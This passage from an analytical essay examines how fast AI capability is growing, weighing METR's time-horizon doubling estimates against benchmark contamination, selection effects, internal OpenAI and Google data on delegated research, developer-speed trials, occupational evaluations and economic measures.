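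The estimated doubling time could depend heavily on who is timed. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If specialists needed a fifth of the recorded time for tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon, but the full time for tasks near GPT-4's, the two-model doubling time would rise from 5.0 to 7.7 months. If they needed only an eighteenth of the recorded time for the tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon, it would be about 14 months, still faster than Moore's law.

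Some of Witkin's evidence, however, suggests faster growth. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates measured task length proportionally more for short tasks than for long ones, so removing it would shorten the early models' horizons most and make growth look faster.

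Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the main collection, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Barry's note includes a partial test that leaves out the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the newer set. This usually changed the 50 percent horizon by only 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, to just over seven hours. Nearly all of that drop came from four research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

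Witkin is right that METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times. He also says that nobody can calculate proper intervals from such a sample. Barry's and ErnestScribbler's analyses estimate the variation between people, but neither can correct for how METR chose those people. METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared.

Some readers pointed to METR's study of other benchmarks, many of which show similar exponential trends. Witkin replied on Transformer that those benchmarks share the same weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train hard on all of them. The agreement between benchmarks is still some evidence for the trend, since errors in different sets of tasks are unlikely to produce the same slope by chance. It is weaker evidence if companies are deliberately improving their models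 on all the benchmarks at once.

### Fourteen tasks and targeted training

During 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks were in that range. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training models. A company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally, because customers want those skills too.

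Uneven training can also lower a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four, and METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were hacking contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have limited the model's cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, the horizon partly reflected company policy as well as the model's ability.

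The post claims more broadly that METR's method produces an exponential almost automatically. It reproduces the trend using only each model's overall score, without data on which tasks the model solved. The shape of the success curve is not the cause. In a reply, a METR employee replaced the usual curve with a deliberately crude one and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of about that length and found a similar trend with wider intervals.

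The METR employee gave the same explanation as Lewis, that scores rise steadily on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours. But the method does not guarantee a steady rise. One reader pointed out that whether a newly solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it. If models had stopped improving for a year, the chart would have gone flat.

The objection that companies train their models on tasks like METR's is harder to dismiss. If they had always done so to the same degree, every measured time horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would be right. But they have probably done it more since 2024, when reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became common, so some of the faster recent growth may be specific to the kinds of task METR uses.

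### What to hold constant

A growth rate is easiest to interpret when only the models change. Spending per task, the software around the model and the selection of models have also changed in METR's record.

Ord argues that much of the recent growth in AI capability comes from letting models do more computation on each task, which raises the cost of each use. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available model had become more expensive. A hypothetical example shows how this affects a doubling time.

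| | Spending per task | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $1 | 1 hour |
| New model, one year later | $1 | 2 hours |
| New model, one year later | $10 | 4 hours |

The horizon doubles every six months if buyers spend whatever gives the best result, and every twelve months if they keep spending $1 per task. The six-month figure better reflects what the best AI can do, and the twelve-month figure technical progress. Moore's original law was closer to the twelve-month measure, because he tracked the circuit size with the lowest cost per component. METR's trend is closer to the six-month measure, since METR checks that each model has enough tokens to finish. If spending per task stopped rising, METR's trend could slow even if research continued at the same pace.

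The tools given to a model also affect its measured horizon. METR adjusts the scaffold for each model, and in January 2026 it also changed the software in which it runs its tests. On the same original tasks, the change lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270 minutes, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from 3.7 to 3.4 months. On the full set of newer tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either software, so the software change probably explains only a small part of the steeper trend.

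METR fits its trend line to models that set a record when they came out, which was 17 of 33 models on the original tasks and 11 of 14 on the newer ones. This is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but it favors models whose measured horizons are too long by chance. If two models both have a true horizon of two hours, and METR measures one at 90 minutes and the other at 160, only the second may count as a record. Such errors become more likely as companies release more models. The data is also incomplete, since in mid-2026 METR had no published horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If a missing model would have set a record, the frontier looks lower than it was until METR tests another model as good.

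### A few years against half a century

From 1975 to 2024, the number of components on the largest chips doubled almost 26 times. The time horizon doubled about 12 times in less than seven years, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Those years include only one clear change in how developers train models, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, whereas Moore's law continued through many comparable changes in how chips were made.

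Early estimates based on only a few years of data have often been wrong. In 1965, Moore based his first estimate on about six years of integrated circuits and found a rate twice as fast as the one that has held since 1975. OpenAI estimated from five years of data that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, but growth then slowed.

The seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* seems to have been too long. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that this rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. To allow for faster growth, she made 24 hours her central forecast, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, after Kinniment and colleagues had tested newer models on longer tasks, the reported horizon was about a working week.

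That result is a rough test of the rates METR published in January. The projections start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and run for one year.

| Rate, newer tasks | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 197 days, since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days, since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days, since 2024 | 93 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours |

The middle rate came closest. The longest window included years of slower growth, and the rate from the shortest window overshot by a factor of more than two. This is a single test, and the reported figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the result cannot rule out either of the other rates. But it is a reason not to quote 89 days as the current pace of AI.

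Someone who fits trends to several time windows and quotes the fastest will overstate the rate, even if every fit is correct. In the invented example with a true doubling time of six months, suppose a separate line is fitted to twelve different models in each of six years. Chance makes some lines steeper than others, and the steepest will show a doubling time of about 4.6 months on average, even though the true rate never changed. People who quote AI trends also choose among benchmarks, success rates and versions of the same test, which gives them more chances to find a fast trend.

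Fitting only recent data can still be right if there is a reason to do so other than the steeper trend. The arrival of reasoning models is one such reason. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time they appeared, though perhaps only for work that is easy to check. An analyst who fits the trend from that point should say so, also report the rate for the whole record, and test both rates on models released after the fit.

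## Evidence from real work

Records of real work also show fast gains in 2026, at least in AI research. At OpenAI, the odds that a coding agent would finish a delegated task without help doubled about every four months between March and October. But the tasks agents finish reliably there are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. People's measured productivity has also grown much more slowly than METR's time horizons.

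In May 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, so Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why the models had not automated more work. Part of the answer is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a task's goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

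### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, models that can write programs, run them and act on the results. To study how often the agents succeed, OpenAI has an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken (*Research acceleration*, September 6, 2026). OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In the six months before publication, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

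In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method to estimate how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October | Growth in the odds | Doubling time of the odds |
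|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold | 4.6 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more before it reaches 100%. The odds of success can keep doubling and are easier to compare with METR's results. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the most recent rate, the odds should double about every 4.2 months. OpenAI's two figures are on either side of 4.2 months, which makes them the best evidence that the recent pace on METR's tests extends to paid work.

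OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. The same model will succeed more often if researchers learn which tasks suit it, and less often if they attempt harder ones. A model also estimated the task lengths, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The odds of unaided success were 11 times as high for monitoring, a much larger difference than seven months of progress made. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25 percent as a 75 percent failure rate, which is too harsh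 because some of the remaining tasks probably succeeded with human help.

Use of the agents grew faster than their success rates. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and in October, $2,400. That is a doubling about every month, but part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Running time is an input, like training compute, and does not measure how much useful research the agents produced.

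In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60 percent with agents could do as much as the full team without them, each person's output would be about 1.7 times as high. This is a large effect for a new tool, but the estimate is rough because it relies on people's answers to a hypothetical question.

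Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment. Their criticism fits METR's tests, in which Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker on work that requires judgment. The interviewed researchers said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

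### Google's steadier picture

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published that month by the news site Decrypt, reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It also reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

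Progress can be fast even when the index is steady. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady index rules out a speedup only if equal steps represent equal gains. The 88 percent figure is easier to interpret. People were still involved in that share of changes, and the 12 percent made without them could double only three times, to 96 percent, because a share can't exceed 100 percent.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account a month later. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the quality and fast release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four of these models between October 13 and November 18. The two accounts are compatible if AI sped up some steps without much changing the overall pace, or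 if its contribution grew after the October assessment. The report deserves more weight because it assessed the question directly, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement.

### A gap of 33-fold or more

The writer Ramez Naam thinks internal data from OpenAI and Google show that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80 percent success, then compared them with horizons based on the companies' data. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as the internal figures.

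The conversion gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of September 1, 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This seems to contradict the fast growth in unaided success. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates, using the geometric mean of each range of task lengths, largely removes the contradiction.

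| OpenAI's agents, unaided | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. By this calculation, agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but the length of task they could finish 80 percent of the time hardly changed. This happened because success rates rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the task length for 80 percent success is much further below the length for 50 percent success.

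The 80 percent row is sensitive to small changes in the results, because both ranges of task length are far above 16 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the formula would give an 80 percent horizon of 36 minutes. These worse results would have more than doubled the horizon and brought the doubling time under five months. The slow growth at 80 percent is therefore much less certain than the fast growth at 50 percent.

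### Testing the objections to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics: the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The conversion is imprecise. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier tasks, and the extrapolated 26.7 hours is well above that. But five points on the Epoch index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points to explain a 33-fold gap. That is more than the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Errors in METR's human timings are also too small to explain the gap, since ErnestScribbler found that they could change horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

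The gap also appears without the Epoch index. In METR's November tests, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of about a working week. If their 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long, as in METR's original study, it is about eight hours, or 40 times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI.

A lead by Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with the internal records of OpenAI and Google. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's data with extrapolations for the same models. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's agents do better at work. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but The Rundown AI notes that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's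 progress had roughly doubled does not settle the question either, because it was based on well-specified tasks.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR removes impossible tasks from its tests, but a researcher may ask for something that no one could do, or that depends on a file the agent cannot open. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94 percent of the others to succeed at 80 percent overall. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, this makes the 80 percent horizon about five times shorter, but the 50 percent horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If more than 20 percent of requests are impossible, no agent has an 80 percent horizon.

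The two sources may also define an hour of human work differently. METR's task lengths are closer to how long outside contractors take, and on METR's own software, contractors took at least five times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, an hour in its data could correspond to five hours or more in METR's. Together with another factor of five from impossible tasks, a factor of five here would produce a 25-fold difference, most of the 33-fold gap.

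Both factors are guesses, and the short internal horizons are also imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If work inside the companies is similar, a small change in the success rate could move a 12-minute horizon almost anywhere in that range. Naam's exact ratios therefore deserve little confidence, but his main point is sound, because missing files and unclear requests are part of ordinary work.

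### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure whether AI makes people faster without assigning a horizon to the model. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's survey, which also relies on people's impressions.

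METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed up developers, and that the true effect was likely larger than the raw estimates. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to do that work without AI, so the trial lost the tasks on which AI helped most.

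Returning developers went from 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster, a 1.45-fold improvement in speed. METR's time horizon grew more than fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 late that year. The comparison is rough, but even a speedup well above the estimate would be much smaller than the growth in the horizon.

We would expect such a difference if AI helps with only part of a job. If AI makes a share of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by:

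speedup = 1 / (1 − share + share / s)

When AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup of that half raises the figure to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2 unless AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI made a similar point in September, writing that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

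METR's method also works less well now that many developers run several agents at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour and each finishes a task, the time per task could be counted as an hour or as 15 minutes. Finishing each task faster is no longer the main benefit, so a trial that times one task at a time can miss much of the gain.

### Grading work by professional standards

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas,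 relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

These results show that models with equal benchmark scores can perform very differently at work. Epoch AI has no earlier round of the same test, so the results do not show how fast models are improving. An organization that did not write the capabilities index might choose different tasks and get different results.

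The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI's work from people in those jobs. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models produced at least minimally sufficient work about 50 percent of the time in mid-2024 and 65 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

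The odds of success thus rose from 1 to about 1.9 in 15 months, a doubling every 17 months. On METR's tasks, the odds would double about twice as fast if horizons doubled every seven months. The 17-month doubling time is close to House's version of Moore's law, although the two measure very different things. If the odds kept doubling at that rate, models would succeed at about 92 percent of these tasks by mid-2029, within the researchers' projection of 80 to 95 percent. The researchers expected near-perfect work to take several years longer.

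Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could spread through the economy. In a crashing wave, models suddenly go from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at almost everything. The paper found a rising tide, because success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. In that case, a time horizon is nearly useless as a summary. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.1. A 15-point rise in success on 3.5-hour tasks, from 50 to 65 percent, would then extend the 50 percent horizon from 3.5 hours to more than 250.

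The study ended before the faster progress of 2026, so its results are not evidence against OpenAI's newer figures. It also covers a far wider range of occupations, and gains may be slower in most of them than in software and machine learning.

### What money measures

Money has a true zero, so a company can truthfully report that its revenue doubled. Anthropic, for example, announced in September 2025 that its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months, a doubling about every three and a half months. But revenue depends on several things at once:

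revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

If a company triples its customers, each customer uses the product twice as much, and the price halves, revenue triples even if the model stays the same. Revenue can also stay flat or fall while the technology improves. If the price of a given result falls 13-fold in a year, customers must buy 13 times as much of it to keep revenue level.

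OpenAI reported that the number of weekly business users of Codex had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering since February 2026. These differences reflect adoption rather than how much Codex improved at each kind of work. Engineers had started using it earlier, so their numbers grew from a larger base.

The same caution applies to the length of tasks people delegate. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6 percent of individual Codex users in a sample had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure is based on what users requested, whether or not Codex completed it. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at organizations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17 percent in June 2026. Because the starting share was so close to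 zero, a tiny difference in it would greatly change the growth factor.

Investment is an even less direct measure of ability, because the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies now spend on AI equipment and buildings reflects what they expect to earn from it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US economic output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. Much of the spending goes to imports, which add nothing to domestic output. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

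Productivity, or output per hour of work, would be the most relevant economic measure because it reflects what people get done, but it changes slowly even in good times. If it grows 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years. A technology that raised growth to 3 percent would shorten that to about 23 years. That would be a very large gain by historical standards, but productivity would still grow far too slowly to confirm or refute a claim that AI capability doubles every few months.
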